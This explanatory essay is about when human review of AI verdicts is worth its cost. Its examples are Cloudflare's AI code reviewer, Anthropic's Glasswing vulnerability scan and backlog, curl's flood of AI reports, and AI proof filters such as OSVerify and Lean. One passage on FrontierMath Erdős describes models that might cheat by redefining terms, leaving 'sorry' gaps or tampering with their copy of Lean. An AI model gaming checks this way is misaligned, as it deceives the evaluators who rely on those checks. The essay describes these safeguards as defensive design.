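Pricing errors works well when they are frequent and easy to value, such as bugs that take an hour to fix. *A layman's note on a class of frequentist hypothesis testing problems* (2015) compares pricing errors with capping one error rate, using a simple statistical test with known costs. Capping one rate at 5% leaves the other at 36%. If each error costs one unit, the expected cost is the sum of the two rates, or 0.41 units. The best threshold sets both rates at about 16% and reduces the expected cost to 0.32 units.

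A fixed limit makes more sense when people can't agree on the costs, or when a customer or regulator has already set a maximum error rate. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) adds that assigning a cost may be morally unacceptable, as with a medical test that might miss a fatal disease.

*Imbalanced classification* (2020) explains that if an operator adjusts the threshold until the error rate measured on a test set equals the limit, the true rate may well be above it. Neyman-Pearson methods such as the one in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) use a stricter threshold to leave a margin for this uncertainty. When the limit is on misses, the stricter threshold produces more false positives.

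### When is human review worth its cost?

A similar calculation shows when a verifier should act alone. Let q be the probability that its verdict is wrong, C the cost of acting on a wrong verdict, h the share of wrong verdicts a reviewer would correct, and R the cost of each review.

Without review, the expected cost is qC. With review, it is R + q(1 − h)C, because the company pays for the review and still suffers from the errors that the reviewer fails to correct. Review is therefore cheaper only if it prevents more loss than it costs, and the verifier should act alone when

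hqC < R

Suppose a review costs $5 and the reviewer corrects 90% of wrong verdicts.

| Cost of a wrong verdict | Skip review if the chance of error is below |
|---|---|
| 10 cents | any value |
| $100 | 5.6% |
| $5,000 | 0.11% |
| $1 million | about 1 in 180,000 |

A $5 review isn't worth paying for to prevent a 10-cent error, or any error that costs less than about $5.56, even if the verifier is always wrong. For a $5,000 error, skipping the review makes sense only if the verifier is wrong less than about once in 900 verdicts.

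Less reliable reviewers make review less worthwhile. If the reviewer corrected only 30% of wrong verdicts, the limit for a $5,000 error would rise from 0.11% to 0.33%, because each $5 review would prevent fewer errors even though the verifier was no safer. The value of h therefore matters as much as the verifier's error rate, and it varies widely across studies of human reviewers. The derivation also assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct verdict. If they sometimes do, R should include the expected cost of those mistakes.

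The rule compares acting with review and acting without it, but sometimes it's better not to act at all. Suppose a wrong verdict costs $5,000 and has a 0.3% chance of occurring, so the expected loss without review is $15. A reviewer who corrects 30% of errors saves $4.50 on average, so a $5 review isn't worth buying. But if the action is worth only $2 to the user, the agent shouldn't take it even without review.

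### Chow's reject option

This rule is a version of one that the engineer C. K. Chow worked out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for pattern-recognition systems that can "reject" an input, meaning decline to classify it. As Franc and colleagues present Chow's rule, each wrong answer and each rejection has a cost, and the system should reject an input when the expected cost of answering is greater than the cost of rejecting. If a rejected input goes to a person who never makes a mistake, h is 1 and the verifier acts alone when qC < R, which is Chow's rule.

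An action approver can make two kinds of mistake, so it needs two thresholds. Suppose that allowing a dangerous command costs $5,000, blocking a harmless one costs $50, and reviews cost $5 each and correct 90% of errors, as before. The approver should allow a command without review if the probability of danger is below 0.11% and block it if the probability is above 89%. A person should review everything in between.

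A verifier can block alone more often when mistaken blocks cost less, even if its precision is low. In the million-command example, only 2% of flags were correct, so a person should review them if each mistaken block costs $50. If the agent can easily find another way to do the task, a mistaken block might cost only $2, which is less than the $5 review needed to prevent it. The verifier should then block flagged commands without review, even though 98% of the blocks would be mistakes.

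Cloudflare limits the harm from a mistaken block by letting people override it. Its AI reviewer can block a merge on its own, but a human reviewer can force an approval by commenting "break glass". Cloudflare reports that engineers did this 288 times in a month, for 0.6% of pull requests. That low rate is reassuring, but it isn't the false-positive rate, because developers can also get past a mistaken finding by changing their code or replying that they won't fix it.

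*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. The problem is worst for the most serious errors. In the example above, the verifier has to distinguish a 0.05% chance of danger from a 0.5% chance, and most people would call both "almost certainly safe".

An organisation with a fixed number of reviewers can avoid setting R by limiting how many cases it sends them. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends this when the exact cost of a referred case is unknown and the bottleneck is how fast people can process cases. If 43 reviewers can handle 4,128 commands a day, the verifier should send them the 4,128 for which review would prevent the greatest expected loss. It still needs to rank the commands correctly, but its probabilities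 don't have to be exact.

### Are the costs just guesses?

Critics can object that nobody knows S or C, and that a few catastrophes may account for most of their value. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 wrong verdicts cost $100 each and the other costs $10 million. The average is then about $10,100, and by the rule above the verifier can act alone only if its chance of error is below about 0.055%. If only 1 in 10,000 wrong verdicts costs $10 million, the average falls to about $1,100 and the limit rises to about 0.5%.

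Ordinary performance data won't show which of these is closer to the truth, because an operator would need to see thousands of wrong verdicts to tell, and the worst of them would already have cost $10 million each. Trębacz raised a similar concern about OpenAI's reviewer, saying that relying on practical metrics could favour what the company can measure over the worst cases.

One reply is that every threshold implies a judgement about how bad misses are compared with false positives, so refusing to write the numbers down only makes them harder to challenge. This is a good argument against choosing a threshold by feel, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks a company has no right to trade a serious harm against reviewers' wages, even if it states the numbers openly.

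Many decisions don't require a good estimate of what an error costs. If someone estimates the cost at 10 cents and the true figure is $5, the estimate is off by a factor of 50, but a $5 review still isn't worth it. Better estimates matter mainly when the expected cost of an error is close to the cost of a review.

A fixed limit on misses doesn't protect against catastrophes by itself, because it counts all misses equally. A verifier that misses 5% of dangerous commands meets a 5% limit whether the missed commands delete temporary files or a company's customer database. The operator also has to set a stricter limit for the most serious cases or require a person to approve each one.

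Cloudflare uses a version of this approach to decide how closely to review a change. A change of up to ten lines normally gets only two AI agents, but any change to a security-sensitive file gets the full set. A single critical finding blocks the merge, but a single warning in otherwise clean code doesn't. Sorting cases by severity is also a form of verification, and it can produce its own misses. Cloudflare's system recognises security-sensitive files by their names and locations, so a dangerous change to a file with an ordinary name could get a lighter review.

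Operators can also make errors less harmful. If a server keeps deleted branches for 30 days, a colleague can restore one in a few minutes, and a $5 review before each deletion is no longer worthwhile. This doesn't help with a leaked customer database, because operators can't retrieve the copies.

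## What happens when AI finds software flaws faster than experts can confirm them?

In the review-load formula, correct and mistaken flags count as the same amount of work. When the flags are for security flaws, correct ones take much longer to handle, because someone also has to fix the flaw. In Anthropic's 2026 scan of open-source software, about nine in ten of the findings that people checked were real, yet the backlog kept growing.

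### Anthropic's open-source scan

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations search their own software for security holes with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company was then withholding from the public because attackers could misuse it. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the top two of four severity levels.

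| High or critical flaws, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic sent 175 of the 530 reports without anyone assessing them first, relying on the model's own severity rating. Another 827 confirmed flaws were still to be reported.

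Six outside security firms did nearly all the assessments. The assessors rejected 165 findings and judged about three times as many (493) to be real but less serious than the model had rated them. For a team that only has time for serious flaws, the model's precision was 62.4%.

Severity is hard to judge from source code alone. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) compares the model's ratings with later ratings for 27 flaws listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Only one of the eight flaws the model rated critical kept that rating. The model classified another� flaw, in a program called Temporal Server, as letting an attacker take control of other users' workflows. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

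Anthropic estimated from the 62.4% that the scan would eventually yield nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. This assumes that the unassessed findings are as accurate as the assessed ones. Echo, the security company that compiled the figures for Help Net Security, doubted that the assessed findings were a random sample. If they weren't, the precision across all findings could be lower. Assessing only 400 randomly chosen candidates would be enough to estimate the overall precision to within about five percentage points.

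### What one triage involves

Security teams call the assessment of a finding "triage". In Anthropic's process, a reviewer first reproduces the problem and reassesses its severity. If the flaw is real, the reviewer checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for the maintainers.

The maintainers then have to decide whether they agree, design a patch and make sure it doesn't break anything else. They also release the new version and usually publish an advisory listing the affected versions. Finding the first affected version can mean testing releases that are many years old. Anthropic says high and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but this is elapsed time, and the hours of work aren't public.

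Let t be the hours it takes to triage a finding, w the further hours that a real flaw requires, and P the precision. Each real flaw then costs

t / P + w hours

and 100 findings cost 100(t + Pw) hours. The table uses invented values of 4 hours for triage and 20 hours for everything after it.

| Precision | Hours per real flaw | Hours per 100 findings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 500 |
| 15% | 47 | 700 |
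| 50% | 28 | 1,400 |
| 90% | 24.4 | 2,200 |
| 100% | 24 | 2,400 |

Raising precision from 5% to 90% cuts the work per real flaw by three-quarters. Raising it from 90% to 100% cuts the remaining work by less than 2%, because almost all of that work is on real flaws.

The last column rises with precision because a team can close a false report after triage but has to fix a real flaw. A team whose 100 reports include 90 real flaws gets far more security for its time than one whose reports include five, but it also needs more than four times as many hours, which volunteers may not have.

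AI can do some of this work too. Anthropic says companies used its Claude Security product to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to go through volunteer maintainers. But AI-written patches also need checking. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an account of its tests with Mythos Preview, reports that a few of the model's patches fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else.

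### The backlog by November

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the scan, which covers flaws of every severity. The table compares the dashboard's counts for 2 November with the May counts that Help Net Security and Anthropic published. The November counts include findings by other Claude models.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
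| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, the firms reviewed about 27 findings a day, while the models added about 91. By November, about 28,000 candidates had not been sent to a firm or directly to a maintainer. At 27 a day, reviewing them would take nearly three years, even if the scan stopped.

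Work was also piling up after triage. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of these had been reported to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates of known bugs. Anthropic says many more are real flaws that it and the firms haven't had the capacity to report.

In May Anthropic gave three reasons why so few flaws had patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they customarily get before details become public, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. The first reason has since weakened. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those reports would still have had no known patch five months later. Unannounced fixes and duplicate reports account for an unknown share of the reports without a known patch.

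Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% precision figure can include bugs that someone else had already reported or that the maintainer will never fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings in Anthropic's public ledger and questions the figure on that basis. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, also found only 217 entries marked as fixed, compared with the dashboard's 629 patches. Anthropic calls patches a more reliable measure of impact than its true-positive count, although patches come much later.

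### curl, where most reports were wrong

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, and it runs in phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg leads the small team that maintains it. From April 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting real vulnerabilities. It ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, and Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The share of reports that described a real vulnerability had reportedly fallen from about 15% to under 5%. The team therefore went from reading about seven reports for each real flaw to reading more than twenty, and many of the bad ones described problems that an AI had made up.

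At the same time, the project moved its security reports from HackerOne, a platform built for them, to the code-hosting site GitHub. Only eight reports arrived there in a month, one of them valid, as Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] February 27, 2026*. But GitHub had no way to publish rejected reports or label them as AI "slop", and it emailed the full text of confidential reports. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that reports had dropped sharply since the bounty ended, though he wasn't sure whether this was because the rewards had stopped or people hadn't found the new place to report.

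The relief was short-lived, as Stenberg reported in a May post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). He said that the team was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that their quality was far higher than ever. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of another of his posts, the share of valid reports had returned to about 15%. Ending the bounty probably discouraged some people who were guessing for money, but it can't explain why the remaining reports became so much better. Improved models are the likelier cause.

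By November, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, Stenberg wrote in a post on rewriting curl in Rust. As of May, it had confirmed 188 in its whole history. The maintainers were now spending their time on flaws they couldn't dismiss.

### When is a bug a vulnerability?

curl also received findings from Anthropic. In May Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in its code. After several hours of checking, the team accepted one and judged three to be false positives, as Stenberg recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

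In November the project received 45 more reports from OSS Scanner, a service through which Anthropic scans open-source projects that sign up for it. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security impact | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

In the completely wrong report, the scanner had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

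The scanner's precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct flags, and 91% if any real bug counts. The 11% is compatible with the 90.8% that the outside firms had found in May, because Anthropic's true positives include real bugs that an attacker can't normally reach or that a project doesn't consider a security matter. The curl project had also recently become stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the 11% is lower than it would have been under the earlier standard.

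Each of the 36 ordinary bugs needed a fix, so the maintainers' effort was not wasted, even though they had been told to expect something else. When Stenberg wrote, 11 of the bugs in the batch were still unfixed. But he notes that AI tools tend to find problems no user has ever run into, often through combinations of options nobody would use.

The team has tried several ways to reduce the load. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July. The maintainers caught up on other work and recovered, and they know of no problems the pause caused, but a pause only delays reports that people still intend to send. Since 26 October the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. This affects most of the queue, since over 90% of the reports in recent years were below high severity. Stenberg hopes that more people will share the work, but he admits that the change doesn't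 reduce the work per report and gives attackers a little more time to exploit minor flaws.

The curl project can't ignore minor vulnerabilities, because CVE has an appeals process and another organisation can list a genuine vulnerability if curl refuses to.

### Hedged findings at Cloudflare

Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview and other models on more than fifty of its own code repositories. It found that a model asked to look for bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. Findings hedged with words like "possibly" and "could in theory" vastly outnumbered the solid ones. Cloudflare considers speculative findings acceptable when a model is exploring, but "ruinous" for a triage queue, where a person has to dismiss each one. Projects in C and C++ produced more false positives than those in languages such as Rust that prevent many memory errors.

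Cloudflare still tells its search agents to over-report so they miss fewer flaws, and then filters what they find. About fifty agents work at a time, each looking for one type of attack in one part of the code. Another agent, with different instructions, then tries to disprove each finding and isn't allowed to add any of its own. Cloudflare says this removes much more noise than telling the first agent to be careful. Later stages merge findings with the same cause and check whether an attacker could reach the flaw from outside.

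Mythos Preview's findings took less work to triage because they had fewer hedges and clearer reproduction steps. Cloudflare doesn't publish how many findings each stage removes. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with the model, and its team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers.

### Confirmation by execution

The most useful evidence Mythos Preview could attach to a finding was a working demonstration. The model wrote code to trigger the suspected flaw, then compiled and ran it in an isolated environment. If the program misbehaved as predicted, that confirmed the finding. If it didn't, the model used the failure to revise its hypothesis and tried again.

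Memory errors suit this method especially well. A tester can build the program with a tool that monitors every read and write, then run it on the test input. If the program writes past the end of the memory it reserved, the tool stops it and reports the exact line. The tester doesn't have to trust the model's explanation, just as someone using a formal proof checker doesn't have to trust the proof's author.

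In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, competing systems earned points for a vulnerability by submitting an input that triggered it. The organisers could confirm the claim by running the program on that input. They could then test a patch by running the same input again and checking that the program's normal functions still worked.

Rejecting every finding that lacks a working demonstration removes most invented flaws but also some real ones. An attempt to demonstrate a flaw can fail because the flaw doesn't exist or because the model hasn't found the right input. Flaws that depend on exact timing may appear in only one run out of thousands. This requirement is therefore better suited to a volunteer project with too many reports to read than to a bank searching its own payment system.

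Some flaws never make a program crash. Suppose an online shop lets a customer apply the same discount code twice. The program runs as written, and a demonstration shows only that the second discount works. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the shop intended. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* calls business logic like this the highest-risk gap, particularly when an AI wrote the code and nobody recorded its purpose.

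A demonstration can confirm a flaw without causing a crash if the software clearly breaks a rule. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a widely used cryptography library, and built an attack that forged certificates, the files that prove a website's identity. No legitimate program should accept a forged certificate, so there is little room to dispute that the flaw is real.

SRLabs, a security consultancy, suggests starting work on a finding only once it comes with a short program that reproduces it, a failing test, or an argument showing how untrusted input could reach the dangerous code. Accepting arguments leaves room for flaws that are hard to trigger, but a person has to judge each one.

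Demonstrating a bug may not reduce triage much. The OSS Scanner reports came with reproducers, and 36 of the 45 still turned out to be ordinary bugs. Running them showed that curl misbehaved, but the team had to decide whether any real application used curl that way and whether an attacker would gain anything.

### Should maintainers receive unvetted reports?

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send findings without waiting for the outside firms, and by 22 May it had sent 1,129. Others asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

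There is a good case for sending them, because maintainers know their code better than an outside firm does and can often judge severity faster, as with the Temporal flaw. Waiting is also risky, because an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaw while the report sits in a queue. Stenberg said of the 45 curl reports that if the project hadn't asked for them, other people with AI tools would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately.

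The drawback is that the work moves from firms that Anthropic pays to maintainers, who are often unpaid. VulnCheck criticises OSS Scanner for this shift. The work can also arrive all at once. A maintainer who worked on one flaw at a time and took two weeks over each could patch only six in the customary 90 days.

OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched on 8 October, lets each project choose for itself, so both groups of maintainers can get what they want. But a maintainer who agrees to receive every report may not know how many will arrive or how many will be duplicates. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports by early October. The November count was 3,225, after Anthropic found that many reports described the same bugs and stopped counting the duplicates. Anthropic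 could have removed at least some of them before anyone had to read them.

SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic set aside $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their projects. The credits can pay for automated triage and draft patches, but not directly for maintainers' time.

Stenberg says curl may reconsider its place in OSS Scanner if the findings stay this trivial. Leaving would risk missing serious flaws. In September, an Anthropic researcher used the same scanner to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The report included a complete demonstration, and the curl team confirmed it within hours.

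## Can an AI filter spare mathematicians the checking of wrong proofs?

A security tester can often confirm a flaw by running the program. Mathematicians write most proofs in prose, which no computer can run, so somebody has to read them. A language model can produce hundreds of candidate proofs in a week, most of them wrong, and for any given problem only a handful of people may be able to tell which are right. A filter can remove some of the wrong ones before those people start reading.

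### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions and conjectures, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind spent a week running a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site still marked as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

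Aletheia's verifier, which reads solutions in ordinary mathematical language, passed 212 answers. The team could not have graded answers to all 700 problems, and even 212 were too many for its few specialists. A larger group of mathematicians, most working outside their own fields, quickly cut the list to 27, accepting that some of their judgements would be rough. The specialists then studied those 27 and consulted outside experts when they knew a proof was correct but not whether it was new.

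Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question itself was open-ended. These are the results for the other 200:

| Outcome | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the problem Erdős intended | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

That is about 15 gradings for each useful result. Only five of the 13 answers contained a solution that seemed new, and three of those solved only part of a problem. The team graded 40 answers for each of the five. Its experts thought none of the five would make a research paper by itself.

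The filter still saved a lot of reading. Without it, the team would have had to read 700 answers, or about 54 for each of the 13 useful ones. But the team graded only the answers the verifier passed, so nobody knows how many good ones it rejected. A random audit of 50 rejected answers would have given a rough estimate, but even if all 50 had been wrong, the other rejections could still have included two dozen good answers.

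Feng and colleagues published these failures on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. They point out that people who claim AI is accelerating mathematics usually count the successes and leave out the hours experts spend on wrong answers.

### Why the correct answers took longest

The longest and hardest part of the project was finding out whether a correct solution was already in the literature and whether it answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. A reader can stop checking a proof as soon as they find a fatal error, but if the proof is correct, they then have to search for an earlier solution. That search has no clear end, because failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

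A 1981 paper had already answered one problem in an offhand remark, though its authors seemed unaware that they had settled an Erdős problem. Another problem was a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The team's count of new solutions fell from nine to five as people found earlier work.

A model may also reproduce, without citing anyone, a solution it absorbed during training, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They read Aletheia's reasoning for the three solutions it seemed to have rediscovered and found no direct copying, but couldn't rule out that the ideas had reached the model indirectly.

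Working out the intended meaning was hard for a different reason. Nobody had given Aletheia the definitions used on Bloom's site, and some technical terms have several valid meanings. For example, "convolution" can refer to more than one way of combining two functions, and a deep question about one can be trivial for another. Sometimes the website or Erdős had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem that the site had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. The team learned that Erdős's wording in that paper was flawed only after consulting outside experts.

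A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 flawed answers and left 63 to grade, about five for each useful result. The team would still have had to investigate the meaning and history of those 63, which was the slow part.

### How OSVerify reads a proof

OSVerify, the Stanford filter, works in four steps.

1. **Split the proof.** A model divides the proof into two consecutive parts and then divides each part again. With the usual two rounds of splitting, this gives up to seven pieces of text to examine: the whole proof, two halves and four quarters.
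2. **Propose errors.** For each piece, the model receives the problem, the full proof and the piece to concentrate on. It lists possible errors and explains how each could invalidate the proof.
3. **Validate each error.** A validator considers one proposed error at a time. It decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is serious or minor. It repeats this 16 times, and the error's score is the fraction of runs that found it serious.
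4. **Pass or reject.** The proof's score is the highest score of any of its errors. OSVerify rejects the proof if that score reaches the threshold.

Suppose a proof divides both sides of an equation by x − 1. The model flags that x might equal 1 and that a standard result has no citation. The validator rates the division as serious in 14 of 16 runs and the missing citation as serious in none, so the proof scores 0.875. If the threshold is 0.5, OSVerify rejects it. If the problem had stated that x is greater than 1, a good validator would have dismissed the first objection too, and the proof would have passed.

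Nie and colleagues separate finding errors from checking them because finding an error means searching the whole proof, while checking a specific objection is a much narrower task. They tested this on research-level proofs with a standard measure of how well scores distinguish right from wrong. On this measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the same model scored 0.68 when judging whole proofs and 0.90 when judging individual errors.

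The second check also matters because models report errors that aren't there. A simple alternative is to have a model read the whole proof 16 times and reject it if any reading finds a problem. On two of the three test sets, this always rejected more than 10% of the valid proofs. Requiring more than one reading to find a problem before the proof is rejected works better, but on most tests additional readings stopped helping much after the first few dozen.

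Nie and colleagues then trained the validator on errors labelled as serious or not serious. They labelled any error proposed in a valid proof as not serious. For invalid proofs, they showed a model the reference answer and labelled an error as serious only if the model judged it serious in at least three of five readings.

### How much reading does it save?

The next table gives results with gpt-oss-120b, an openly downloadable model, when the filter may reject at most 5% of valid proofs. Putnam100 contains undergraduate competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains research-level ones. The last column applies the review-load formula, assuming that 5% of the candidates are valid and that the filter rejects 5% of those.

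| Test set | Method | Wrong proofs rejected | Proofs read per valid one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No filter | 0% | 20 |
| Putnam100 | Voting | 38.4% | 13.3 |
| Putnam100 | OSVerify | 70.4% | 6.9 |
| Putnam100 | OSVerify, trained | 89.6% | 3.1 |
| FirstProof-Eval | Voting | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| FirstProof-Eval | OSVerify | 58.0% | 9.4 |
| FirstProof-Eval | OSVerify, trained | 62.3% | 8.5 |

The trained filter cuts a mathematician's reading by more than four-fifths on competition problems and by a little more than half on research problems, where qualified readers are scarcest. The difference grows when valid proofs are rarer. If 1 candidate in 100 is valid, a mathematician using the trained filter reads about 12 competition proofs or 40 research proofs for each valid one.

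On the third test set, Hard2Verify, training brought no further gain. The untrained validator already confirmed nearly all the serious errors proposed, so the filter could improve only by finding more of them.

Nie and colleagues used fairly weak models because the newest ones might have solved the test problems, and they wanted to imitate the case where a problem is too hard for the verifier. This seems a sensible way to study open problems, and it is encouraging that the weak models caught errors in Putnam100 proofs written by much stronger ones. It is unclear how much a filter built on a frontier model would gain from the same method, since voting might also work better with a better model.

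The figures are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each threshold on the same proofs they used to measure the filter. On new problems, it may reject more than 5% of valid proofs. The 70.4% result for the untrained version was unstable, varying by about 14 percentage points when the researchers resampled the model's judgements. After training, the variation was under two points.

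In a separate study with frontier models, OSVerify reviewed 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area. It found a nontrivial mistake in every one, and human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after revision. If the filter had treated those mistakes as serious, it would have rejected 11 papers whose main results were right. Rejecting a proof for one serious error makes sense when most of the proofs are beyond repair, but when most are nearly right, the list of errors is more useful than the verdict.

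### What does the Lean proof checker settle?

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models can write proofs for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and results already proved, so nobody has to read the proof to know that the theorem holds.

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, use Lean to test AI models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. The benchmark comes from the research institute Epoch AI. A model has up to $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each conjecture.

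The rules are designed for models that may cheat. A program called Comparator checks that the statement in the model's submission is identical to the one in a trusted copy of the conjecture. Every definition the statement depends on must also match, because a model could otherwise redefine "prime number" to make the conjecture trivially true. The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, so a model can't assume the result or leave a gap with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Comparator then runs the entire proof through the kernel again in a sealed environment, in case the model has tampered with its own copy of Lean. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment.

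GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. Together, the five models failed more than 330 times without giving any mathematician a wrong proof to read.

First Proof, another test of AI on research mathematics, accepts proofs in ordinary language. In its second round, 30 expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Each new AI system will require the same work again. OpenAI, which took part in the first round, wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

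Lean's disadvantage is that it produces misses. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, particularly if the argument relies on results missing from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which the model must then prove as well. According to Feng and colleagues, only a tiny proportion of the research literature exists in Lean. A mathematician who ignored every proof without a Lean version would never read a wrong proof but would miss an unknown number of correct ones. A human referee can also return a promising but flawed proof for repairs, as First Proof's referees did.

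However, formalising proofs may be getting faster. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that an OpenAI model took about 88 hours to develop a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

### Is the formal statement the intended one?

Lean guarantees only the theorem as written in Lean, which may be a wrong translation of the ordinary mathematics. For FrontierMath Erdős, most of the formal statements came from an existing public library. An AI translated the other 18, and Bloom checked each translation himself. This took far less reading than hundreds of attempted proofs would have, and each statement can be reused for every model that tries the problem. The saving is smaller when a model works on thousands of different problems, because each one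 needs its own statement.

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, try to automate part of this check. Their method combines three tests:

- **Meaning.** One model compares the Lean statement with the original. Another translates the Lean code back into English without seeing any comments, and a third compares that translation with the original.
- **Numbers.** Where the statement is an equation, a program evaluates both sides at sample points. This will usually expose a wrong sign but can overlook a single point where the equation fails.
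- **Vacuity.** A program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other.

The vacuity test is needed because anything follows from a contradiction. If a mistranslated theorem assumes that a whole number is both greater than 10 and less than 5, Lean will accept a proof of any claim about that number. Mei and Douglas added the test after finding contradictory assumptions in one of their own theorems, which had passed the translation check.

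The method was tested on 471 statements, 289 of which were wrong. It accepted five of the wrong statements, compared with 28 for a single judgement by the model GPT-5.5. But it also flagged 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for the single judgement. It therefore caught 23 more wrong statements but flagged 50 more correct ones, about two for each extra error caught.

This trade-off looks favourable because most of the statements in the test were wrong, some of them deliberately altered. If 1 statement in 20 were wrong and the error rates stayed the same, each additional catch would bring about 66 needless flags. Mei and Douglas accept more needless flags in return for more catches because other people will rely on the library they are building. They formalised about 1,000 entries from a reference work on mathematical functions in two person-months, or roughly 20 minutes of human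 time per entry, with people deciding the cases that the AI agents couldn't resolve.

Reviewing the method's flags also exposed errors in existing collections. Mei and Douglas had initially assumed that all 617 statements in a set from research-level formalisation projects were correct, but experts found 205 defects in the set.

Even a correct formal statement doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026 with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two different proofs. If so, someone who studies the paper because it comes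 with a Lean proof is reading an argument that Lean never checked.

### Is the result new, and does it matter?

Lean can verify that a proof is correct but not that the result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding existing papers that he had missed. Formal proofs of all ten results wouldn't have revealed that the problems had already been solved.

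The same difficulty came up with stronger results. In August 2026, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a paper of nearly 250 pages with a Lean certificate for each of its ten results. Experts then spent days going through it. According to Scientific American, they said that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade.

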